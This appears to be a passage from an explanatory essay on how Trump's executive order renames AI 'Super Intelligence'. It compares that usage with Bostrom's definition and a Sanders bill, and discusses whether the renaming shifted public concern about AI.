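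It isn't always clear which of the two Trump means. At the UN he defined the word as a new name for AI. But Roll Call quotes him saying that whoever "wins superintelligence wins", which sounds more like something nobody has yet than software that millions of people use. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the leaders of six companies signed on the same day as the order, sets out controls for only the most advanced models. In a November post in favour of Super Intelligence, he promised to work with states that want to get rich "by having them", apparently meaning data centres.

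The table shows which machines count as superintelligent under each definition, leaving out the bill's separate test of whether a system could disempower humanity.

| Definition | A spam filter | AI equal to people in most domains | AI slightly better than people in most domains | AI far better than people in virtually all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 book | No | No | No | Yes |
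| The bill's early summary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bill's 23 September release | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trump's order uses "superintelligence", the name of the third stage, for all three stages, which removes the three-stage model's distinction between existing software and the hypothetical machine. The bill also weakens that distinction, though much less, because it sets a lower standard for superintelligence than most primers do and uses the word in the name for its list of precursor traits.

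Courts can probably tell the two meanings apart, because a law can define its own terms. But the president's new name differs from Croxton's "existing term of art" only by a space and two capital letters, which listeners can't hear. Someone who knows the official usage might take a call to ban superintelligence as an attempt to ban ChatGPT. Someone else might hear that a government office already uses Super Intelligence and conclude that the warnings about it were wrong.

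### Whether the new name changed anyone's mind

The statements, the bill and the order can't isolate the effect of the word "superintelligence" on concern about AI. Americans weren't randomly assigned to hear the president say "SI", and the word spread during the same weeks as news of hacking agents, resignations and an election. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the bill as a sign that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the word created the audience.

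The election is weak evidence about the effect of the renaming. The Straits Times reports that voters made AI's poor image clear in the midterms, five weeks after Trump signed the order. The new name had not fixed that image by then, but AI might have been even less popular without it. The exit poll can't show whether it would have been, because it measured how much AI and data centres mattered to people's votes, not how they reacted to different names.

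A pollster could easily measure the new name's effect by asking a random half of a sample whether "artificial intelligence" will do more good than harm, and asking the other half the same question about "Super Intelligence". "Super" might sound impressive to people who have never heard the warnings, but most voters in Bryson Gillette's September poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI, so the new name could remind them of what they fear.

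Any effect so far has probably been small, because few people outside the government seem to have adopted the term. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, but by late November the Hindustan Times described the president's campaign for the term as unsuccessful. Trump's complaints about Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* also suggest that their audiences still mostly hear and read "artificial intelligence".
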